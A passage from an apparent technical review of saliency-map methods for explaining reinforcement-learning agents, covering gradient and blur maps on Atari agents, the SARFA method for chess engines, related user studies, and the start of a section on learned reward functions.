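The maps alone can't establish this. A bright diver means the value estimate is sensitive to those pixels, which would also be true if the network valued divers highly. The idea that the agent mistook the diver for an enemy comes from watching it shoot. The paper's better evidence is that the value estimates did not rise when a diver was available or on board, and that the agent never collected more than two.

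Zahavy and colleagues also concluded that DQNs base their estimates on the score pixels, because maps from several games marked the score digits. They suggested that this might be why agents failed to cope with the second screen of bricks in Breakout, which looks the same as the first except for the score. Each of the game's two screens is worth 448 points, and the best networks of the time scored around 450.

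The maps support the first part, since they show that the value estimate is sensitive to the digits. The score tracks how far a game has progressed, so it could help to predict the return even if it is useless for choosing an action. The maps do not show whether the score causes the failure on the second screen. Zahavy and colleagues propose training an agent that cannot see the score, which would be a good test, but they leave it for later work. They also report a competing explanation. When only a few bricks remained, the ball tended to fall into a fixed bouncing pattern that missed them, so the agent could get stuck before clearing the first screen.

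### Which gradient methods looked useful

Rosynski and colleagues compared six saliency methods on agents, including dueling networks and A3C, that played Breakout and Seaquest. They judged the maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights persisted through most frames of a video. Plain gradients highlighted the game's objects but also so much noise that the researchers considered the method very poorly suited to debugging. Guided backpropagation gave the clearest and steadiest maps, although it marked the Breakout paddle only weakly.

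They also tried Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map of a convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds the maps up, discards negative totals and enlarges the result to the size of the screen. In Seaquest it did not highlight the oxygen bar or the collected divers. Their own variant, which combines Grad-CAM with guided gradients, highlighted game objects after 325 episodes of training, whereas the agent's rewards did not show that it was learning until about episode 1,500. Checking these maps early could save days of computation on a broken network. But the same variant showed nothing for the fully trained version of that agent.

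The maps sometimes marked objects the agent couldn't deal with. One Seaquest agent's value map marked the oxygen bar when the oxygen had run out, but the agent had never learned to surface. This fits the distinction between value and advantage, because low oxygen can predict the end of the game without changing which action the agent prefers. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each action, but the fish it marked had no visible connection to the agent's moves either.

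One objection to preferring guided backpropagation is that it discards negative signals, so its result is not the derivative of V or A. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the weights of image classifiers and concluded that the method partly reconstructs the image, much like an edge detector. Rosynski and colleagues reply that this does not seem to apply to agents, since their maps had stronger contrasts for better-trained agents and helped them find programming errors. Finding errors is real evidence for the maps, but the visual comparison is weaker, because a method that outlines objects will look good to a human judge whether or not the network uses those objects.

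### Why plain gradients are noisy

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) describes three explanations from earlier work. The noise may accurately reflect what the network does, it may come from abrupt changes in the gradient, or important features may have small gradients because of saturation.

The second explanation involves the ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. A network of such units is made of many linear pieces, and its gradient jumps where two pieces meet. Suppose the output rises by 1 as a pixel goes from black (0) to white (1), but in a zigzag whose slope alternates between +5 and −3 every 0.01. The output stays within 0.04 of a straight line of slope 1, but the gradient is either +5 or −3, depending on the pixel's exact brightness. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the gradient can change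 sharply between two images that look identical to a person and that the network classifies the same way.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) proposes averaging the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added, as a remedy. In the zigzag example, the average is close to 1. Beylier and colleagues use this method on game-playing agents with 20 noisy copies per frame. Averaging helps less with saturation, because the gradient stays at zero unless the noise is large enough to move the unit out of its flat region. If the noise in the map accurately reflects how the network behaves, smoothing hides that behavior.

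Another problem is that gradients measure the network's response to changes that never occur in the game. Suppose two neighbouring pixels belong to the same car and always have the same brightness, and the network computes f = 101x₁ − 100x₂. On every real frame x₁ = x₂, so f = x₁, and brightening the car by a small amount raises f by that amount. But the derivatives are 101 and −100, so a map of their magnitudes marks each pixel about a hundred times too strongly. The gradient points towards an image in which one pixel is brighter and the other darker. Training doesn't correct this because no such frame occurs. SmoothGrad doesn't correct it either, because the derivatives are the same for every noisy copy of the frame.

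Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) objected to gradient maps on these grounds in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* and proposed blurring parts of the screen instead. Rosynski and colleagues reply that the problem does not always arise, citing their readable maps as evidence. But those maps came mostly from guided backpropagation, and their plain gradients were noisy, so the objection still applies to plain gradients.

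### Gradient masks in training

Some researchers now use value gradients to train agents as well as to explain them. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, keep the pixels with the highest saliency for a Q-value, black out the rest, and add a penalty to the training objective:

[Q(s,a) − Q(masked s,a)]²

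The penalty pushes the network to give the same Q-value with and without the masked pixels. A second objective trains the network to predict the mask from an altered version of the image. After training on five simulated control tasks, such as walking, agents scored an average of 748 when video replaced the background, ground and shadows, compared with 468 for the best competing method. Using only one of the two objectives gave 362 or 375, and using neither gave 126.

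*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar mask before the agent has any task, so the Q-value is for a randomly drawn objective. From masked images, the network is trained to predict the next image's internal representation after a given action, and to predict which action led from one image to the next. It is also trained to make the same predictions from unmasked images. On four walking-robot tasks, the average return was 341 when the masked predictions had no weight in training, 439 at a weight of 0.5 and 396 at a weight of 1.

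These results are good evidence that the masks help, but weaker evidence that the maps are accurate, because hiding part of an image can make a network more robust even if the choice of pixels is imperfect. A comparison with masks of the same size but randomly chosen pixels would help separate the effect of hiding pixels from the effect of choosing the right ones.

Masking also assumes that a pixel with a small gradient is safe to remove, which is false for a saturated unit. A mask based on a Q-value may favour whatever predicts the return, such as a score display, over a small object that matters only for the next move. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the initial maps being "reasonably good". If an early map omits an important object, the penalty trains the network to do without it, and later maps will omit it too. The sharp maps they show after training therefore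 don't independently confirm that the first masks were right. The 2026 method is partly protected against this because it also trains on the whole image, and the 2026 paper attributes the lower return at a weight of 1 to too much focus on the salient regions.

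## Six Atari games: blur maps of the policy and the value estimate

Greydanus and colleagues proposed blurring parts of the screen as an alternative to gradients, and made blur maps for agents playing six Atari games. The agents for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout scored well above human baselines. The agents for Ms Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro never reached human level, and the researchers hoped the maps would show why.

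All six were A3C agents, so each network outputs a logit for every action and an estimate of V. At each time step the network receives one greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels. It contains an LSTM, a layer that carries memory from one frame to the next, so it does not need a stack of four frames.

### How to make a blur map

To score one pixel of the current frame I:

1. Blur the whole frame with a Gaussian blur whose standard deviation is 3 pixels. Call the result A.
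2. Make a mask M that is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and falls towards 0 around it, following a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
3. Blend the two frames pixel by pixel: I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A. The blended frame is blurred around the chosen pixel and sharp elsewhere.
4. Run the network again on I′ and compare its outputs with the original ones.

If zₐ is the logit of action a for the original frame and zₐ′ the logit for the blended one, the scores for the policy map and the value map are

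S(policy) = ½ Σ (zₐ − zₐ′)²

S(value) = ½ (V − V′)²

where the sum runs over all actions. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs per frame instead of 6,400, and enlarged the result to the size of the screen. They usually coloured the policy map blue and the value map red.

They preferred a blur to a grey patch because a grey patch adds its own colour and edges, which the network may react to, while a blur adds much less. A grey patch might, for example, make an image classifier more confident that a photograph shows an elephant.

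A blur removes more of a small object than of a large one. It dims a single white pixel on black to about 2% of its brightness, so blurring something as small as a ball almost erases it. The middle of a large, evenly coloured area does not change, so a blur map can miss an agent's dependence on the colour of the sky, for instance.

The mask also spreads each object's score over its surroundings, since a blur centred 5 pixels from the ball still blurs the ball at 61% strength. This may partly explain why more than 60% of the saliency fell on the background when Beylier and colleagues adapted the method to a network's last hidden layer and tested it on a custom version of Pong. However, the same was true of plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

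Blurring part of a screen keeps it closer to a real one than changing it along many gradient directions would. But Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that no game state produces the blurred image, so the network's response to it may not be meaningful.

### What the scores leave out

Squaring removes the sign. A bright alien in the value map could be raising the estimate or lowering it.

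The policy score also has the logit problem described in the first section. Suppose the logits for three actions are 2, 1 and 0.5, which gives probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Blurring the ball changes the logits to 1, 1.6 and 0.5, so the second action becomes the most likely. The score is ½ × (1² + 0.6²) = 0.68. If blurring another region raises all three logits by 1, the probabilities stay the same, but the score is ½ × 3 = 1.5, more than twice as high. Subtracting the average change from each logit's change before squaring would remove the problem. Greydanus and colleagues used logits instead of probabilities because the maps looked sharper. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, later found that these maps depend only weakly on the network's output layer.

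The brightness of the policy colour can't be compared with that of the value colour. For a Breakout picture, the code by Greydanus and colleagues multiplies the policy scores by 200 and the value scores by 100 before adding them to the screen. The same picture sets the blur maps beside gradient maps to show that blur maps are easier to read. The gradient maps use different multipliers, and the gradient map for the policy explains half the sum of the squared logits, not the change in the logits. The picture is reasonable evidence that blur maps look cleaner, but it can't show that they are more accurate.

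### The agent's memory stays sharp

The method blurs only the current frame, so the LSTM's memory still holds whatever the network took from earlier, unblurred frames. If the ball is dark in the map, that could mean either that the agent is ignoring it or that the agent has already predicted its path, and the map cannot distinguish between the two.

In a blog post, Greydanus (2017) called memory a major limitation of the technique. The researchers tested memory separately by shrinking its values by 1% and measuring the effect on the policy. There was no clear pattern in Space Invaders, but in Pong and Breakout the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. The researchers acknowledge that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Shrinking the signal from the current frame by 1% at the same moments would have helped check this.

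### What the maps suggested in each game

Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three episodes for each of the three strong agents, 2,000 frames per episode, and looked for patterns by eye. For the weak agents, they showed one frame per game, with only the policy map.

| Game | What the map marked | Reading | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's own paddle, and hardly the ball | The agent has learned a precise series of moves that beats this opponent | No |
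| Space Invaders | One alien, first in the policy map and then in the value map | The agent aims at individual aliens | No |
| Breakout | A section at the far left of the wall, in the value map | The agent has begun to dig a tunnel | Later, by Atrey and colleagues: the pattern did not carry over when they moved the tunnel |
| Ms Pac-Man | Corridors, but neither the ghosts nor Pac-Man | The agent ignores ghosts because being caught costs it no reward | Only in part: the reward for being caught is indeed zero |
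| Frostbite | The goal at the top of the screen, not the next platform | The goal distracts the agent from its next jump | No |
| Enduro | Distant mountains, not a nearby car | The agent uses the mountains to navigate | No |

The Pong agent won more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the computer opponent could not return. The map of a frame before the shot marked little except the agent's paddle, and the researchers concluded that the agent exploits the game's predictability and has overfitted to one opponent. From watching it play, they had earlier guessed that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top.

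The dark ball is weak evidence for this because the LSTM gives the agent memory. An agent that tracked the ball carefully and remembered its course would also be little affected by a blur in one frame. Changing the opponent's behaviour would help distinguish the two, since an agent that tracks the ball might cope well, while one repeating memorised moves would probably fail.

After the kill shot, the saliency centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues find this natural because neither paddle can affect the outcome any more. Their reasoning makes sense for the value map, since the ball's position shows that a point is coming, but it doesn't explain why the ball would matter to the policy when no action makes a difference.

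The Space Invaders maps were meant to show whether the agent aimed at particular aliens or just fired into dense groups. The policy map marked an alien before the shot, and the value map marked it once the agent had fired. This order makes sense, since the choice of target first affects the action and the coming hit then raises the expected return. But the value map also marked an alien that the agent had recently destroyed, which could earn it no more reward. A direct test would have been to move the marked alien and check whether the agent's aim followed.

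In Breakout, the value map was almost inactive in one frame, marked the far left of the wall 20 frames later, and kept marking it for another 70 frames. The researchers had expected possible tunnel sites to be bright from early in the game. They describe the change as a "tunneling mode" that the agent enters within a single frame. A sudden change in the value map shows that the estimate of future reward has become sensitive to that part of the wall, but not that the agent has started to aim there, which is a claim about the policy.

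The Ms Pac-Man example is the most useful for debugging, because the map led the researchers to check the reward and find that the agent gets zero when a ghost catches it. But a caught agent also loses the dots it could have eaten afterwards, so its expected return falls even though its immediate reward does not. Retraining the agent with a penalty for being caught would have tested the researchers' explanation, but they left such uses of the maps to future work.

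Other agents fail at the same game for a different reason. They can be sensitive to a ghost and still not avoid it. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied the blur method to agents trained with PPO, another actor-critic algorithm. They collected 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life in Ms Pac-Man and compared the maps with a model of where expert players look. The maps matched the model more closely in these frames than in ordinary play. In one example, the map marked the ghost, but the agent still ran into it.

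In Enduro, the A3C agent's policy map, unlike the dueling network's advantage map, did not mark a car that the agent needed to avoid, which fits the agent's poor results. Greydanus and colleagues are guessing when they write that the agent "presumably" uses the mountains to navigate.

Researchers often interpret blur maps without testing their interpretations. Atrey and colleagues found 11 published claims based on these maps, nine of which offered explanations of the agent's behaviour. Only one of the 11 came with further experimental evidence.

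### How the maps change during training

Greydanus and colleagues also saved copies of the strong agents every ten million frames of training and made maps of the same screens for each copy. In Breakout, the untrained agents' maps were diffuse. Later the policy map concentrated on the ball and paddle, and the value map on the upper left of the wall. In Space Invaders, the maps centred on the shield above the ship for half-trained agents and on individual targets for fully trained agents.

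These changes show that the maps depend on what the network has learned as well as what is on the screen. But the screens came from games played by fully trained agents. An early copy would rarely have reached a wall with a tunnel in it, so its map may be diffuse partly because the position was unfamiliar.

Guo and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they changed one training setting, the discount factor, and kept the screens the same. Their Breakout agents' maps mainly highlighted the ball when the discount factor was 0.9. At 0.9999, when distant rewards count almost fully, the maps highlighted the number of lives left, and at 0.99 they highlighted both. This would be expected if the maps reflect the agent's planning horizon. Maps of agents that differed only in their random seed were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92 across six games. This makes it less likely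 that the maps are accidents of one training run, although a flawed method can also produce consistent maps.

### Agents trained to cheat

The best evidence for the blur method comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues knew in advance what the maps should show. They used a strong agent as the expert and added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The row had one position per action, and the position for the expert's most probable action lit up. They then trained new agents, which they called overfit agents, to predict the expert's choices. These agents could succeed by reading the hints and ignoring the game. They trained control agents the same way but with random hint pixels, so the controls had to learn from the ball, the paddle and the other objects.

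Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human baselines. The researchers could not tell the overfit agents from the control agents by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. They highlighted the hint pixels for the overfit agents and the objects in the game for the control agents.

The control agents make this convincing. Both kinds of agent had hint pixels on their screens, so a method that just highlighted small bright dots would have marked the hints for both. The difference must come from what the networks had learned.

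The researchers do not report scrambling the overfit agents' hints to see whether their play collapsed. In some frames, these agents' maps marked the ball as well as the hints. This test would have shown whether the agents could still use the ball or whether the marks on it were false.

### The student survey

Greydanus and colleagues then asked 31 students at Oregon State University to compare an overfit agent with a control agent in Breakout. The students first watched videos of both agents without saliency maps and answered multiple-choice questions. They then watched the same videos with maps and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy:

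| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% (11 students) | 58.1% (18) |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% (15) | 25.8% (8) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |

Participants also judged what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Without maps, 67.7% thought the overfit agent used the ball, while 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels when shown the maps. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% without maps to 32.3% with them, probably because its map also marked the paddle and bricks.

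The maps seem to have helped, but the evidence is modest. Seven more students answered the robustness question correctly with maps than without, but the paper does not report how many switched in each direction. If seven switched to the correct answer, the control agent, and none switched away, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 64 times. If ten switched to it and three switched away, the chance would be about one in 11. All the students also saw the plain videos first, so some may have improved just from a second viewing. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have controlled for this.

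Even with maps, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the control agent. The survey tests whether people can read an accurate map, and students who trusted an inaccurate one would presumably have followed it in the same way.

### Why hint pixels are an easy test

Greydanus and colleagues call the hint-pixel example "contrived" in the workshop version of their paper. Maier and colleagues note that it is the only case in which the Greydanus team verified its maps. Unlike someone inspecting an ordinary agent, the team knew where to look, because it had planted the cue, and it had a matched agent without the cue.

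In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and tested whether four gradient-based methods revealed it. On hand X-rays with the tag, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps of a normal classifier that did not use the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a bright tag was poor evidence that the classifier relied on it. When the cue was a blurred background instead, all four methods struggled to reveal it.

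Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether classifiers were fit for use. People who saw SmoothGrad maps did not conclusively reject the faulty classifiers, even when told which cues to look for. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. Adebayo and colleagues did not test blur maps of game-playing agents, and the control agents in the Atari experiment did not produce the same false alarms. Their results are therefore a reason for caution about unknown cues but do not provide direct evidence against the blur method.

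The hint pixels also suit the blur method unusually well. They are small and far from the other objects, so a blur can almost erase them without affecting the ball or paddle. They directly encode the expert's action, so removing them should have a large effect on the logits. They are also new in every frame, so the agent has little need for its memory. An agent that depended on the ball's speed would be a much harder case, because no single frame shows the speed and there is no separate patch of screen to blur.

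## A chess move: why changes in Q-value highlight the wrong pieces

Removing a chess piece can change how good every move is, whereas a hint pixel can be removed without affecting the rest of the screen. Puri, Verma and colleagues examine how this affects saliency maps in *Explain Your Move* (2019). In their main example, the chess engine Stockfish plays White and moves a bishop to b6 (written Bb6), where it attacks both Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7. A white knight on a4 protects the bishop, so Black can't take it without losing a piece in return.

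A good map of this move would mark the knight and the two black pieces under attack. White's queen, on d1, has no part in the tactic. But without it White would be much worse off after any move, so removing it changes the Q-values of Bb6 and every alternative. Maps based on changes in Q or V therefore mark the white queen.

Stockfish 10, the version in these experiments, searches ahead through possible moves and rates the resulting positions with heuristic rules. It is not a reinforcement-learning agent, and gradient methods do not work on it. Perturbation still works because it needs only a score for each move, which serves as the Q-value. Puri and colleagues report the same problem in maps of LeelaZero, an engine trained by reinforcement learning.

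### Object saliency

One of the methods they criticise is object saliency, which Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed for Atari games. A program finds the objects on the screen by comparing it with hand-made pictures of each type of object. It then paints over one object at a time in the background colour and runs the network again. If a* is the action the agent chose and s⁻ is the state without the object, the object's score is

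w = Q(s,a*) − Q(s⁻,a*)

The score is the drop in the chosen action's Q-value when the object disappears. Unlike the blur scores, it keeps its sign. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) calls an object with a positive score "good" and one with a negative score "bad". In Ms Pac-Man, we expect a pellet to be good and a dangerous ghost to be bad.

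A good object in this sense need not favour the chosen action. Sundar (2018), in *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, describes a map of a Ms Pac-Man agent that is about to go left. The map marks pellets above and to the left of the agent, but also a row of pellets below and to the right. Sundar reads the second row as support for going left, since the agent might go there afterwards. A simpler explanation is that every pellet adds to the return the agent can expect, whichever way it turns first. The map can't distinguish between these readings because it shows only one action's Q-value. (Sundar also uses the term "reward saliency", but for the change in an object map from one step to the next. That is a difference between two Q-value maps, not a map of a reward function.)

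Since Q = V + A, the drop in Q is the drop in the state value plus the drop in the advantage. For White's queen, almost all of the drop comes from the state value. For the knight on a4, much of it comes from the advantage, because Bb6 stops working while other moves remain about as good as before.

### How SARFA scores a piece

Puri and colleagues propose a method called SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. It removes one piece, asks the engine for new Q-values, and considers only the moves that are legal both with and without the piece. The score takes four steps:

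1. Convert the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function. The chosen move's share is P(s,a*) = exp Q(s,a*) / Σ exp Q(s,a), where the sum runs over all the moves.
2. Calculate how far this share falls when the piece disappears: Δp = P(s,a*) − P(s⁻,a*).
3. Leave out the chosen move and compute the shares of the other moves among themselves, before (p) and after (p⁻) the removal. Measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D = Σ p⁻ ln(p⁻/p), which is zero if the shares stay the same. Then set K = 1/(1 + D), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the change grows.
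4. Take the harmonic mean of the two results: S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

Step 2 measures what Puri and colleagues call specificity. If removing a piece lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the shares don't change, so the white queen should score close to zero.

Step 3 measures relevance, and a black pawn on c6 shows why SARFA includes it. Removing this pawn leaves the Q-value of Bb6 unchanged but makes another bishop move, Bb4, more attractive. The share of Bb6 falls, although the pawn has nothing to do with why Bb6 works. The change among the other moves should make K small and so keep the score low. SARFA needs this correction because it uses shares, whereas object saliency already gives the pawn a score of zero because the Q-value of Bb6 hasn't changed.

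### Three perturbations worked through

The following example, which is not from the paper, shows how well the correction works. Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and chooses the first, whose share is 0.665. The last column of the table gives the drop in the chosen action's advantage, where V is the average of the three Q-values, as in the dueling network.

| Effect of the removal | New Q-values | Object saliency | Δp | K | SARFA | Drop in advantage |
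|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers all three by 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers only the chosen action by 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.243 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Raises only the second action to 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.937 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first row describes the white queen's case, which SARFA handles correctly. Object saliency gives the same score in the first two rows, so it doesn't distinguish a piece that matters to every move from one that matters only to the chosen move.

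The third row follows the pattern of the c6 pawn, and here SARFA's relevance term K helps little. It lowers the score only from 0.329, the value with K fixed at 1, to 0.325, which is still more than four fifths of the second row's score.

This happens because SARFA takes the harmonic mean of Δp and K, which is close to 2Δp when Δp is much smaller than K, so K hardly affects the score. The relevance term halves the score when the divergence D equals 1 + 1/Δp. For a Δp of 0.2, D would have to reach 6, compared with 0.067 in the third row. Divergences of several units do occur when a hopeless move becomes a good one. If the third action started at −6 and rose to 2, D would be about 4.5, and the relevance term would cut the score from 0.47 to 0.23. SARFA can therefore suppress a piece like the c6 pawn, as it does in the published map, but only if removing the piece greatly changes the alternatives.

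The drop in advantage differs by a factor of two between the last two rows, even without a relevance term. With 30 legal moves, the factor would be much larger, because raising one alternative's Q-value by 1 raises the average by only 1/30. Puri and colleagues compared SARFA with Δp alone, K alone and three other ways of combining them, but not with the advantage. In chess, however, engines often represent a forced mate by an arbitrarily large number, which would dominate an average over all moves.

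SARFA also has no meaningful score for a piece that counts against the chosen move, such as a defender that makes it less effective. Removing such a piece makes the move more attractive, so Δp is negative and the harmonic mean no longer makes sense. Object saliency gives the piece a negative score.

### The scores depend on the units of reward

Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes the shares that softmax produces. These are the SARFA scores for the second and third rows of the table at three scales, again calculated here:

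| Original Q-values | Lower only the chosen action | Raise only the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 200, 100, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The two features tie at the largest scale, and both of their scores are close to zero at the smallest. Chess engines usually report scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so switching from pawns to centipawns changes the scale by a factor of 100. The drop in advantage would be 100 times larger, but the ranking of features would stay the same.

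The problem also occurs in Atari games. In the trained Seaquest agent that Wang and colleagues examined, the Q-values of the best two actions differed by about 0.04 on average. Softmax would split their combined probability 51 to 49, so even a perturbation that reversed their order might barely change their probabilities. The scale of Q-values can also vary within a game. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* reports a Pac-Man agent with Q-values around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. Adding the same amount to every Q-value doesn't change the softmax output, but if the gaps between actions grow with the Q-values, saliency scores from different states aren't comparable.

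The problem disappears if the agent's network outputs logits, because softmax is then part of the agent's policy and Δp is the actual fall in the action's probability. Puri and colleagues also made SARFA maps for the A3C agents that Greydanus and colleagues had trained on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. These maps highlight smaller regions than the original blur maps, but they aren't necessarily more accurate, and SARFA's fidelity on Atari agents needs separate tests.

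### Forty players and fifteen puzzles

Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people solve chess puzzles. They recruited 40 players with Elo ratings of 1600 to 2000 (solid to strong club players) and gave them 15 puzzles of similar difficulty. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
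| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Object saliency | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

SARFA maps raised players' accuracy by about 16 percentage points compared with no map. The paper gives no error bars or counts for each condition. If the 600 answers were split roughly evenly across the four conditions, the gap would be nearly three standard errors. This estimate somewhat overstates the certainty because answers from the same player or to the same puzzle are not independent.

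Puri and colleagues' description of their results doesn't match their numbers. They write that the object saliency maps highlight few pieces and are therefore "marginally better than showing no saliency maps", but in their table, players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took about 25 seconds longer. Swapping the figures for the two older methods wouldn't resolve this, since both are below the result for no map. The figures in the introduction, an accuracy gain of nearly 25% and a time saving of 31% over existing approaches, also don't obviously follow from the table. The large differences in the table may be real, but these discrepancies are a reason to replicate the study.

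The comparison also depends on how Puri and colleagues adapted the older methods. Greydanus and colleagues designed theirs to blur the screen of an agent with separate policy and value outputs. Stockfish has neither a screen nor those outputs, so Puri and colleagues had to remove pieces instead and use the engine's Q-values. They also wrote their own version of object saliency.

Even a correct result would show only that SARFA maps are good hints. Each puzzle has a single right move, and the map highlights the pieces that matter for it. A chess coach who knew nothing about Stockfish could help players just as much by circling the same pieces.

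Iyer and colleagues set a task closer to understanding an agent. Their 40 participants watched clips of a Ms Pac-Man agent and predicted its next move, half with object saliency maps and half with ordinary screenshots. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. Results varied a lot between clips. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would keep going down towards some pellets. In another, the screenshot group did better. The maps left out the walls and the identity of the objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saliency information.

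### Agreement with experts is not fidelity

To compare the methods automatically, Puri and colleagues asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and labeled a piece important if at least two of them had marked it. SARFA matched these labels better than either older method. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen important piece scored higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one about 92% of the time.

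They also removed one unimportant piece from each position and made new maps. The area under the curve stayed at 0.92, which they take as a sign of robustness. But this figure measures how well the new maps match the experts' labels, not the old maps, so individual maps could have changed considerably without changing the average agreement.

The *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020) page describes the labels as a record of "what experts actually pay attention to", which may differ from what the engine depends on. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, calls agreement with human labels plausibility and distinguishes it from fidelity, which is how accurately a map shows what the model relies on. A model may rely on a spurious cue, or on a valid one that people didn't list. An accurate map would then disagree with the experts.

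Plausibility and fidelity probably overlap in these puzzles, because a forced tactic works for reasons that follow from the rules of chess. The experts may also have considered whether the move would still work without a given piece, which is close to what SARFA measures. Quiet positions, where strong players disagree about why a move is good, would be a harder test.

Mücke and Pfahler (2022) show in *Check Mate* that the choice of reference explanation greatly affects how a saliency map is judged. They trained a network to classify chess positions as no check, check or checkmate, and it reached 99% accuracy on new positions. For checkmates, their reference explanation was the set of pieces whose removal would end the checkmate, which a program can compute from the rules. In one example, four gradient-based maps clearly marked the king and the attacking queen but gave little weight to two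 essential pawns, one blocking the king and one guarding an escape square.

The example alone doesn't show whether the network ignored the pawns or the maps failed to highlight them. But for checkmates, maps made by removing pieces had an average correlation of 0.95 with the reference, compared with 0.47 to 0.72 for the gradient-based methods. This suggests that the network usually did respond to the essential pieces and that the gradient maps understated their importance. For positions without check, the reference was the set of squares that the enemy controls, which doesn't measure the effect of removing a piece. The same network's removal maps had a correlation of about zero with this reference.

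### Removing one piece at a time

SARFA scores a piece by removing it from the board and measuring what changes, but this score may not explain the move. Hammersborg and Strümke (2024), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, point out that a small change often creates a very different position. In their example, two positions differ only in where one black pawn stands, but the same group of pieces is mostly harmless in one and threatens mate in one move in the other. A large score may therefore reflect a tactic created by removing the piece, rather than the piece's role in the original position.

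Puri and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. SARFA can't score a king, because a position without one is illegal, and it can't show that an empty square matters. It also tests pieces separately, so if either of two knights could protect the bishop, removing one might change nothing and both could score zero. The formula doesn't cover the bishop itself, because Bb6 is not a legal move without it. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* describes a method that moves pieces to other squares as well as removing them, so it can score a king. On 102 puzzles, it performed about as well as existing methods.

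Hammersborg and Strümke train a copy of a chess network together with a second network that hides as many pieces as it can, so the copy never receives the hidden information. The resulting saliency map can still be hard to interpret. In a mate-in-one puzzle, it gave the king that was about to be mated a low score. They suspect that the copy could infer the king's position from the rook beside it, because this arrangement is common. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its score rose. The map also describes the copy, which may not use the same information as the original network.

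Marking the white queen is a mistake only if the map is supposed to explain the move. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, explains the value of a position instead. He uses Shapley values to divide Stockfish's estimate of White's winning chances among the pieces. In one drawn position, two white rooks contribute +0.28 each and a black queen −0.56. Shapley values can credit two pieces that do the same job, but they average over boards with many pieces missing, so a piece's score doesn't measure the effect of removing only that piece from the current board. The method is also slow, taking about five minutes for 14 pieces plus the kings.

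## Learned reward functions: the missing goal and the score display

Apart from the hand-worked gridworld, every example so far has explained an agent's values or its policy. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency maps to networks that predict reward. To their knowledge, they were the first to use neural-network interpretability methods on reward functions.

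### Why inspect the reward function

A learned reward function can depend on something that accompanies good behaviour but isn't the reason for it. In an example from Michaud and colleagues, a system learns a reward function from watching people drive. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the system learns to reward braking when the light is on. An agent trained on this reward would probably be unsafe.

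One way to check a learned reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. But if the agent does badly, it is often unclear whether the reward function is wrong or the training failed. It would also be better to find a faulty reward function before training an agent on it, and certainly before deploying that agent.

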